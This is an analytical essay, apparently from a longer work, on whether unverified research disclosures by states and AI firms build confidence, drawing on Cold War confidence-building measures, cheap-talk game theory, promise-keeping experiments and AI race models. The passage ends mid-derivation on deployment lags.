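# Disclosing research plans without verification as a way to build confidence between states and between firms

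## What counts as disclosing research plans without verification?

A research disclosure is an announcement by a competing state or firm of the research it plans to do, is doing, or will not do. Often it includes no procedure for rivals to check it, such as laboratory visits or computer audits. In the 1970s, European diplomats began using voluntary statements about military exercises to lower the risk that one side would misread the other. Governments and AI companies now make comparable statements about artificial intelligence. The practical question is whether these statements help rivals predict the speaker's behaviour.

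A recent disclosure shows what a rival may learn from a published plan, and the limits of that knowledge. On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War signed a six-page memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the new name for the Department of Defense. It lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technologists to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. The first users must demonstrate the projects within six months.

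A military planner in a rival capital learns from this document where the Pentagon wants to put its effort and how fast. The planner also learns about the Secretary's attitude to risk, since he tells his commanders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what their makers want. The planner has some reason to believe the document, because a Secretary who used it to fool foreigners would also misdirect the staff it addresses. But it also mentions "special initiatives" in a classified annex, so the public list could mislead even if every item on it is true.

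Some follow-up came within the six months. On 3 June, Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reported that the Pentagon's AI office had picked 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event at Camp Blanding, Florida, from 22 to 26 June. On 25 June the department unveiled Agent Network, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Both pieces of news came from the Pentagon, and unveiling a project is less than demonstrating it. The planner has mostly gained more statements from the same source, though the 25 companies would know if the Swarm Forge event didn't take place.

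### Four kinds of statement

The January memorandum is mainly a plan ("we will study X"). A plan states an intention, which its maker can later revise without having lied. The Camp Blanding announcement is an advance notice. It gives the date and place of an activity, so anyone able to watch the place will know within days whether the notice was accurate.

A report of current work describes research already under way, so it is either true or false when a state or firm issues it. A later change of course does not excuse a false report, as it might excuse an abandoned plan. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, exchange reports of this kind about their biological defence research. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, lists the forms they use.

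A promise to refrain from research is the hardest statement to confirm, because however many laboratories turn out to be empty, a secret one could still exist. A moratorium, a declared pause that the declaring party can end, is one such promise. Puscas observes that states in multilateral talks have agreed to constraints less often than to exchanges of information, and that they have accepted constraints more often between two countries or within a region.

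One document can contain several of these. The memorandum's six-month deadline turns part of the plan into a loose advance notice, and a rival can check that part sooner than the rest.

### Promises without law and without inspectors

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step that reduces a rival's uncertainty about one's intentions or activities without itself limiting weapons. A cap on the number of large military exercises qualifies because it doesn't limit the arsenal. A promise not to pursue a line of research fits this definition less well, since it may prevent a weapon from being developed, but it still counts as a research disclosure.

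The term entered diplomatic language through the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), where 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). They agreed to notify one another at least 21 days before any manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops, giving its purpose, area, expected duration and the strength of the forces. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its border with another European participant. Hosts would invite foreign observers, but each host decided how many could come and on what conditions. Under the Act, notification "rests upon a voluntary basis". A US government paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called the notices and observer visits "modest but significant", and recorded that the smaller European countries had pressed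 for them.

The Final Act was politically binding, meaning that governments publicly promised to follow it but no court could enforce it. Finland, the host, informed the United Nations that the text was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, explains that a state that breaks such an agreement owes no reparation and faces no judicial remedy, but the parties still can't behave as if they had agreed nothing. His example is a 1908 understanding in which Japan agreed to curb the emigration of labourers to the United States as long as the United States passed no discriminatory law to exclude them. It lasted until Congress passed such a law in 1924.

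Fastenrath, in *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents*, says that such gentlemen's agreements rest on trust in one's partner instead of law. The 1908 case suggests that they can also rest on each side having a fair view of what the other is doing. American officials could count the labourers who arrived, and Japan could read the laws that Congress passed.

Verification is an agreed procedure, such as inspection or auditing, by which others check whether a statement is true or a promise has been kept. It is separate from legal force. Gleason, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit, associates the word with legally binding treaties and notes that officials often say "monitoring" when a measure is voluntary. But states have sometimes agreed to verification without a treaty. The Stockholm Document of 1986, a successor to the Helsinki Final Act, was politically but not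 legally binding, and it contained measures that the parties could verify.

A state can monitor a rival without an agreed procedure or the rival's help by using national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence. Washington and Moscow relied on these enough to forbid interference with them in successive nuclear treaties. National technical means also make uninspected statements more credible. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States after it invaded Ukraine. Missile launches are difficult to hide from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines, so a false notice would probably be exposed within a day.

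For research, public sources may be more useful than satellites. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, published a report on an earlier Pentagon plan for the responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) gives the report's main finding, that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete as of April 2026. Foreign governments could read this finding even though they had no right to inspect the programme.

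Such openness depends on domestic habits that can change. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts had urged the office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor had done. A rival that had relied on the predecessor's publications would have reason to want the same.

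### Predictability, trust and compliance

The standard United Nations definition of a CBM, which Puscas cites, includes building mutual trust as one of the purposes. Trust is a demanding aim, and it is easy to confuse with predictability and compliance. Trust means believing that a rival wishes one no harm, while predictability means being able to forecast what the rival will do. Compliance means that the rival has kept a promise, which is difficult to know.

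The January memorandum may well improve forecasts while damaging trust. A planner who believes it now expects faster work on military agents and swarms from a department that describes its situation as a race. Russia's launch information is a clearer example of predictability without trust. It helped the United States distinguish one type of missile activity from another when few in Washington thought well of Russia's intentions. Allies who trust each other completely can still be surprised by each other's research.

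Compliance requires a promise. The memorandum promised foreigners nothing, so no foreign government can accuse the Pentagon of a breach if Open Arsenal fails. Even under a treaty, establishing that someone broke a promise can take years. According to Gleason, the United States raised concerns with Russia about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014 and declared a material breach only in December 2018. He describes gathering evidence as mostly technical work, but the finding of non-compliance as a political decision.

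He also says that, for treaties, US governments have asked for enough information to detect in good time any violation that might alter the strategic balance, rather than every violation. The same standard suits uninspected disclosures. Applying it means comparing the detection lag, the time between a departure from a stated plan and a rival's noticing it, with how much advantage the departing side could gain in that time.

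An uninspected statement is more likely to serve predictability than any other aim. Predictability requires only that a party's actions reliably match its announcements, and a hostile party can meet that requirement as well as a friendly one. Some disclosures are therefore useful even though they don't produce friendship.

### Why research is harder to watch than weapons

A research project can be harder to observe than an exercise with 25,000 troops, which fills roads and railways, because the project may consist of a few dozen people and some rented computers. However, the memorandum promises investment in data centres, which satellites can photograph, although the photographs will not show whether the computers inside are planning supply routes or choosing targets.

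This is the dual-use problem, and it troubled arms control long before AI. Gleason recounts that when American and Soviet negotiators discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet side wanted to count the space shuttle as a weapon because it could manoeuvre, had a robotic arm and could bring objects back from orbit in its payload bay. The Americans refused and proposed to limit only dedicated anti-satellite weapons that the other side could tell apart from ordinary spacecraft. Early research seldom has features that reveal its purpose in this way. Shoker and colleagues argue that developers can adapt one base AI model to very different purposes, so possession of the technology is little evidence of how its owner means to use it, which makes it easier to lie about planned wrongdoing.

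Research plans also change as results come in. A general who gives notice of an exercise knows roughly what will take place, but a laboratory director who announces a five-year programme is guessing about the later years, and a good director drops projects that fail. The Pentagon's memorandum allows for such changes. It calls for "rapid iteration", treats failure as a source of learning, and directs that future funding follow measured results, so its list of seven projects is not a fixed forecast.

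An honest plan may not be followed, so an outsider needs to separate a changed plan from a false one, which its maker did not intend to follow when announcing it. The maker of an honest plan may later choose otherwise, or may still profess the plan but lack the means to carry it out. The responsible-AI plan seems to involve some of both, and neither requires anyone to have lied when the plan came out. According to Military Times, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. The January memorandum then ordered the AI office to bring existing policy guidance into line with the new strategy.

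A rival may be unable to distinguish these cases for a long time, because in each of them the announced work fails to appear. If it mistakes a changed plan for a lie, it will discount later statements that are true, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will keep relying on a party that deceived it. It helps to know whether the party announced the change itself, and how soon. Evidence that the party was secretly doing contrary work when it made the original statement also helps, because it points to deceit in a way that mere inactivity does not. A promise to refrain is stricter. A party that gives notice before it resumes has withdrawn the promise, but one that resumes without notice has broken it, even if it was sincere at the start.

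### A test for each case

Three questions apply to any disclosure, whether it came from a government, a company or a group of scientists: did it change what rivals expected, was it true, and how did others later learn whether it was true? The first is often the hardest to answer, because an accurate statement may have no effect if rivals ignored it or already knew its content. Rivals' reason to believe a statement depends on whether it is cheap talk, which its maker gives up nothing to say, or a costly signal, which a deceiver would have to give up too much to imitate. The third question is about timing as much as method. A satellite may settle the matter in minutes and an auditor in a year or two, but an archive may take decades, long after the rival has had to decide what to build.

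The answers for the January memorandum are partial. No public evidence shows how foreign planners revised their expectations. The department reports activity under two projects, Swarm Forge and Agent Network, within the deadline it set for itself. A rival can learn about the work in the classified annex only through its intelligence services.

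## Why would a rival believe a statement it cannot check?

A planner who reads a rival's research plan will want to know what the rival gains if others believe it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, makes this suspicion precise. It also shows that cheap talk, meaning unverifiable statements that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, can be informative.

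Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain this with the example of a job applicant called Sally. An employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know how able she is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her performance, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing. She can make any claim just as easily in both cases, so her credibility depends on whether she and the employer want the same thing.

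Russia's missile launch notices resemble the case in which Sally tells the truth, because neither Russia nor the United States gains if someone mistakes a test for an attack. A promise not to develop a weapon may resemble the other case, because a state that is secretly developing it also wants its rivals to relax.

Many interests overlap only in part. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects both. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own conduct, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

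A vague research plan may be the most precise one that a rival can believe. Suppose a laboratory's progress on a weapon lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and its rival begins by thinking every value equally likely. The laboratory would like to seem 0.1 further along than it is, which would earn it respect without frightening the rival into a crash programme. The rival could not rely on an exact figure, because it would subtract 0.1 and the laboratory, expecting this, would add another 0.1. But the laboratory can honestly say "early" below 0.3 and "advanced" above. The rival then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each interval. A laboratory at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "early". If it wanted to seem 0.25 or more further along than it was, no such division would keep it honest, and the rival would do best to ignore it.

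Some statements are believable because rivals may respond to them in ways that hurt the speaker. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models crises in which a threatened state can build arms, seek allies or strike first, and finds that even cheap talk by an adversary can affect perceptions of its intentions. The Pentagon's January memorandum may be more believable for this reason. Announcing faster work on military agents invites rivals to speed up, so a department that planned to slow down would have little reason to make such an announcement, unless it hoped to deter them. A promise of restraint is harder to believe, because almost any state would like its rivals to think it is holding back.

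### A promise of restraint in numbers

In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The payoffs below are for one of two states, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back yields 4p on average. Racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), which is p + 2. Holding back is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, so the state needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. A state that puts p at one-half will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint.

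Now let the rival make a promise. It is equally likely to be a willing partner, which will hold back, or a determined racer, which will race whatever happens. Every willing partner promises restraint, and so does a fraction q of determined racers. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a rival who promises is a willing partner:

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q)

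The belief reaches two-thirds only if q, the share of determined racers who would lie, is at most one-half. The promise does not change the belief if all of them would lie, but it raises the belief to 80 per cent if only a quarter would, and the state can then safely hold back.

How much an uninspected promise helps depends heavily on what a state already believes about its rival. If the state sees only a one-in-four chance that its rival is a willing partner, it can rely on the promise only if at most one racer in six would lie. If it is already two-thirds sure that its rival is willing, it needs no promise. Uninspected promises are therefore most useful between rivals who suspect each other but have not ruled out cooperation.

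How many racers would lie depends on what they gain by lying. If a determined racer earns 5 when it races against a rival that holds back and 2 otherwise, a lie that the rival believes gains it 3. The racer therefore lies unless the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure is more than 3. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the loss must exceed 30 to deter the lie, which is six times the most the racer can earn. With an even chance, a loss above 6 is enough.

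Courts, allies, customers or the rival itself might punish a racer caught lying. If the penalty were the same for every racer, all of them would lie or none would. In practice exposure would hurt some more than others, so a fraction such as one-half is plausible.

Early exposure also reduces the gain from lying. If the rival discovers the lie halfway through and starts racing, the liar earns 5 for half the time and 2 for the rest, and the lie is worth only 1.5. A longer detection lag therefore increases both the temptation to lie and the damage a lie can do.

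### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk conveys no information in a game of this kind, even between states that both prefer mutual restraint. A state that holds back gets 4 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. A state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival also races. Either way, a state does better if its rival holds back, so it will promise restraint whatever it plans to do, and the rival learns nothing from the promise.

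Two terms from Farrell and Rabin clarify the objection. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise of restraint in an assurance game is self-committing but not self-signalling. In a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, the promise is neither, and Farrell and Rabin see no way for talk alone to produce restraint between selfish players.

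They accept the force of Aumann's argument about the assurance game but suspect that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring about cooperation. The payoffs lend this some support, because a state with the preferences in the table gets 4 by keeping its word to a rival that believes it and only 3 by breaking it. Only a state that expects disbelief has reason to promise restraint and race anyway, so Aumann's objection is most serious where states already assume they won't be believed.

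*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a more formal answer, using a model in which each state knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. A few states have costs so low that they will always arm, and these few can be enough to start an arms race that nearly every state would prefer to avoid.

Suppose that states' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 2, and that arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 0.05. The 5 per cent of states with costs below 0.05 always arm. The risk of facing one of them makes arming the better choice for any state with a cost below about 0.15. Now that 15 per cent of states arm, those with costs up to about 0.34 do so too. The next step raises the share to about 71 per cent, and the one after that includes every state. Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under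 conditions this example meets, an arms race is the only equilibrium without communication, however rare the states that always arm are.

In the next version of the model, each state can send a conciliatory or an aggressive message before deciding whether to arm. In the arrangement that works, states with the lowest costs of arming, including the determined racers, send the conciliatory message to appear peaceful, while the large peaceful majority sends it sincerely. States in between send the aggressive message because they care most about knowing what the rival will do. If both states send the aggressive message, neither arms, since each has learned that the other is tough but not a determined racer. If the messages differ, both arm. If both messages are conciliatory, the peaceful states don't arm but the lowest-cost states do.

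This works because the states in between have identified themselves. When a peaceful state meets a dove, it no longer needs to fear that the dove is one of them, and this breaks the chain of suspicion. If determined racers are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero.

The reply has limits that matter for research promises. In this equilibrium every determined racer lies, so talk works by calming everyone else and gives no protection against the most dangerous rival. It would not help a state that thinks half its possible rivals are determined racers. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which states ignore whatever they hear, so the model shows that talk can stop a race but not that it will.

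Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their types with two British approaches to Germany. In 1912 Britain tried to head off a battleship race, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913. Germany responded aggressively and the race continued. In 1935 Germany was accommodating and agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The British knew that Hitler's true strength was hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk. He did not intend to keep the agreement. The more dangerous government gave the friendlier answer, as the model would predict, but two cases chosen as illustrations do not test the model.

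### Paying to be believed

A state can also back its words with a costly signal. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A state sinks costs when it spends something at the outset that it won't recover, whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized only if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for abandoning.

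The worked example shows why a sunk cost alone may fail to make a promise credible. Suppose a state had to pay a fee before others would believe its promise. A determined racer would pay up to 3, because a successful lie raises its earnings from 2 to 5. A willing partner would pay only up to 2, because being believed raises its earnings from 2 to 4. Any fee high enough to deter racers would therefore deter partners too.

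A sacrifice works as a signal if a racer would lose more by making it than a partner would. Closing a test site might be a loss of 1 to a state that had no further use for it and 4 to a state that was planning to race, so only the partner would close it. Tying hands, or accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, is even less of a burden on an honest state, which loses nothing as long as it keeps its promise. But the penalty deters a racer only in proportion to the chance that someone notices a breach, and breaches in research are often hard to notice. A visible sacrifice now may therefore be more convincing than a large penalty later.

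Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to reassurance between states. Baliga and Sjöström describe his 1997 model, in which "greedy" states want war, "security seekers" want peace, and a state's early armaments can reveal which type it is. In his later work on reassurance, a state makes a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. The concession has to be small enough for a security seeker to risk and large enough that a greedy state would rather not give up the advantage. A series of such concessions can build confidence between states that would never make one large concession.

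Slantchev (2004) observes that military mobilisation fits both of Fearon's categories. A state pays for it whatever happens, and it also improves the state's chances in a war, which changes what the state will later want to do. Dispersing a specialist research team would have both effects too, but would favour restraint, because the state would lose the team's work at once and need time to rebuild the team.

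Repeated dealings can penalize a broken promise without any special arrangement. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and even a determined racer would earn 4 a year from lasting mutual restraint. If it secretly races, it earns 5 a year until its rival notices and 2 a year from then on. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives next year's earnings relative to this year's. If the rival notices after one year, the racer does at least as well by keeping its promise when δ is at least one-third. If the rival takes k years to notice, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. For a five-year lag, δ must be at least about 0.8, so only a patient state would keep its word.

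Reputation also fails to restrain a racer that expects to win outright before anyone can respond, because it does not expect to face the years of punishment. Firms have the same problem. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competitors, one of which proposes that both restrict their output. The proposer would want the other to agree even if it had no intention of restricting its own output. They note that the offer would become self-signalling if cheating led to a punishment sufficiently worse than never having cooperated.

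### Why silence reveals little

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described conditions in which a party can't hide unfavourable information by staying silent. For example, a state might have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 secret weapons projects, each number equally likely, and want others to think it has few. If every state stayed silent, rivals would assume an average of 2, so states with 0 or 1 would prove how few they had. The average among the silent states would then rise to 3, so states with 2 would prove their number too, followed by states with 3. Only states with 4 would stay silent, and rivals would know that a silent state had 4. Economists call this process unravelling.

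Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that these models assume parties can withhold information but cannot lie. That assumption fails without proof, because the state with 4 projects can claim to have none as easily as a state that really has none. Rivals discount the claim from both, so the honest state gains little by making it, and staying silent does a state little harm.

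Another reason research disclosures often fail the condition is that a state can demonstrate a capability but can't demonstrate that it has no secret project. Proof may also expose a design or a location that the state has good reason to protect. A state may therefore have an innocent reason for silence, so rivals can't assume the worst. The classified annex to the January memorandum might contain alarming programmes or just the budgets and sites of ordinary ones.

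### What people do with unenforced promises

Economists have tested some of these arguments by paying volunteers to play the games. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) examined Aumann's objection with students in Barcelona. Charness paired them anonymously and at random in each of ten rounds. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair declared an intended move by ticking a box on a slip, and then both chose. In one version of the game, which requires the same two-thirds belief as the worked example, pairs reached the best joint outcome 21 per cent of the time without a message and 84 per cent with one.

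Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to test whether the students simply felt bound by what they had written. They announced the cooperative move 79 per cent of the time, but only about one in ten of those who announced it then made it. Their announcements influenced behaviour only in games where they could gain by keeping their word.

He also found that when everybody knew the sender had chosen a move before filling in the slip, pairs reached the best outcome only 38 per cent of the time. This was statistically indistinguishable from the results without messages. A promise of restraint may similarly be less convincing when rivals suspect that the programme has already begun.

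Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found a much weaker result with 160 volunteers in Manchester, where both members of each pair sent messages by computer. In a game open to Aumann's objection, messages raised the frequency of the best joint outcome from 5.5 to only 18.5 per cent. When they changed the payoffs slightly, so that a player planning the safe move no longer cared what the other did, messages raised it from 2 to 70 per cent. This is good evidence that Aumann had identified a real obstacle.

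One of Charness's versions required a player to be seven-eighths sure of the other player, as the Manchester game did, and still reached 86 per cent, so that requirement can't explain the gap between the two experiments. Charness suggests that two-way messages are harder to interpret, that people may trust a written slip more than a computer message, or that the groups of students differed. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size depends on details that no planner could carry over to a dispute between states.

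People also keep some promises even when they would gain by breaking them. David Sally in 1995 and Daniel Balliet in 2010 reviewed the wider experimental literature, and both found that communication increases cooperation in games where players gain by acting selfishly. Balliet also found a larger effect for face-to-face discussion than for written messages.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes an experiment in which player A could end the game with $5 for each player or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 unless it came up 1. If A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1, much as a rival may be unable to tell a false research plan from a failed one.

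When B could write a message beforehand, the share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Raising the sum that A could safely take from $5 to $7 made trust less attractive, but messages still raised the share from 8 to 31 per cent. Across both versions, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. Part of that gap may be because people who already meant to roll were more willing to promise, but a promise still helps a listener predict who will cooperate.

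Why people kept their word matters for any comparison with states. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute it to guilt at disappointing someone's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, found that expectations could not account for the effect and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure, intended to rule out concern about what an onlooker might think, and obtained statistically indistinguishable results. Both explanations rest on the conscience of the person who made the promise. A government may have no equivalent, particularly if the minister who made the promise has left office by the time it becomes inconvenient.

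Formal wording may weaken the effect even among individuals. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free-form messages with a sheet with a ready-made promise to roll. With the sheet, 29 per cent of pairs succeeded, which was not significantly different from the share with no messages. A standard diplomatic declaration resembles that sheet more than it resembles a personal note. Charness and Dufwenberg also list politicians' promises, poker and used-car sales as settings where people more or less expect lies and liars seem to suffer little.

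The student experiments are weak evidence about states for other reasons too. The students played for a few dollars or pesetas and knew every payoff exactly. A defence planner faces far larger losses and may not know whether the rival's preferences are those of an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, a difference that reversed the result in Barcelona. The players were also anonymous, so unlike states and firms, they had no reputations to protect. Charness expects reputation to help people coordinate outside the laboratory, but it can only do so if others eventually learn who kept earlier promises.

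## Does disclosure slow a technology race or speed it up?

A disclosure can make a race more dangerous even if it is true and rivals believe it. If a state announces good progress on a new weapon, a rival far behind may give up, but a close rival may skip safety tests to overtake it. Most formal models of technology races concern knowledge of capability, meaning how far along each side is. They matter here because a research plan usually reveals some of its maker's capability as well as its intentions.

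### Knowing that a rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

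Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.55. Winning would then be worth almost 0.55 to that team, compared with 0.4 for losing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.5, where the other team no longer gains by overtaking it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two teams that find out they are equally capable take no precautions.

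A team that knows only its own capability can't react to a near tie. It takes the most risk when its capability is low, because it then expects to be behind, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. If teams don't know even their own capability, each has an even chance of winning. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
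|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1/2, capability up to 1/2 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Shared knowledge is the most dangerous condition in the upper row, where the teams are bitter enemies and capability matters a lot. In the lower row, where enmity is milder and a team can gain more by cutting precautions than by being capable, sharing is safer than keeping capabilities private, because a team with a clear lead has less need to cut precautions.

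Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, since organisations knew their resources but not how difficult AI would be. But teams learn their own capability as they work, so ignorance is hard to preserve, and the practical choice is usually between private and shared knowledge.

### How much a small lead decides

In that model the higher score always wins, but luck also affects real research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck through a quantity they call decisiveness, m. A state whose performance exceeds its rival's by d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e here is the mathematical constant 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when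 m is 20.

They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities run up to 1.44, shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous above it. The threshold of 6 is specific to that example, but the reason for the change is general. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners in a near tie, so discovering a near tie does little harm, and shared knowledge still stops a weak state from gambling in the false hope that the race is close.

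Decisiveness can rise as research proceeds. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast when its bombs would be ready. If other technologies develop this way, openness about progress becomes riskier as the goal gets closer. Exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could also lead states that believe them to cut corners needlessly.

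Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration in a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990, without setting off a race.

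The cases show how the model might apply, but they don't test it. The South African case is the weakest, because the superpowers had thousands of warheads and no reason to race a country with six. The missile case does show that a boast can provoke the build-up it was meant to discourage.

A state's decision to race also depends on how certain it is that the technology is feasible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Greater certainty encouraged racing, while moderate uncertainty widened the range of conditions in which a pause was rational. Under some conditions the two states faced an assurance game, in which Roussel and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how the states signal their intentions.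 A document that announces both a breakthrough and a wish for restraint could therefore give a rival reasons both to race and to pause.

### When firms can choose their speed

These models treat a race as a single decision, so they can't show how a detection lag affects it. That requires a model in which firms act, notice each other's actions and respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) develops such a model with AI companies in mind. It examines when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing, or deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

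Each of two firms continuously picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g whatever the firms do. There is no danger while neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, a rate at which a disaster may arrive and end all profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

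Take α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and let the hazard be a constant h anywhere above the threshold. Two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and each earns profit at a rate of 1. If both pace, moving at speed 1/2 for ever, their profits grow at rate 1/2 and they never face a disaster. The value of this to each firm is

1 ÷ (3 − 1/2) = 0.4

If both race, profits grow at rate 1 but are subject to the hazard h, so the value is 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + h), or 1/(2 + h), which equals 0.4 when h is 0.5.

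The size of the hazard then determines which behaviour can last:

- Below 0.5, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and no agreement to pace for ever can hold.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing, but each would still race against a rival that was sure to race, as in the assurance game.
- Above 1, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead that waits at the threshold gives up profit growth at rate (1 − g)α, which is 1, and escapes a hazard greater than that, so it gains by slowing down even though its rival does not.

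Pacing also has to begin early enough. With a hazard of 0.8, two equally advanced firms that were more than about 0.05 above the threshold would keep racing, because they would lose too much by standing still while safety caught up. Faster progress on safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

### The price of finding out late

The analysis so far applies when each firm sees the other's capability immediately. But AI companies use some models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a firm deploys each model after a lag L, and that until then the rival cannot see the model and it produces no profit or danger.

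A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground for L units of time. When the first of its faster models appears, the rival sees what has happened and races too, but the cheat keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for good. With the numbers above, cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − 0.5e^(−(1.5 + h)L) ÷ [(1.5 + h)(2 + h)]

With no lag at all this equals 1/(2 + h), the value of an open race, and if the rival never found out it would be 1/(1.5 + h). Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4. Solving for the longest such lag gives

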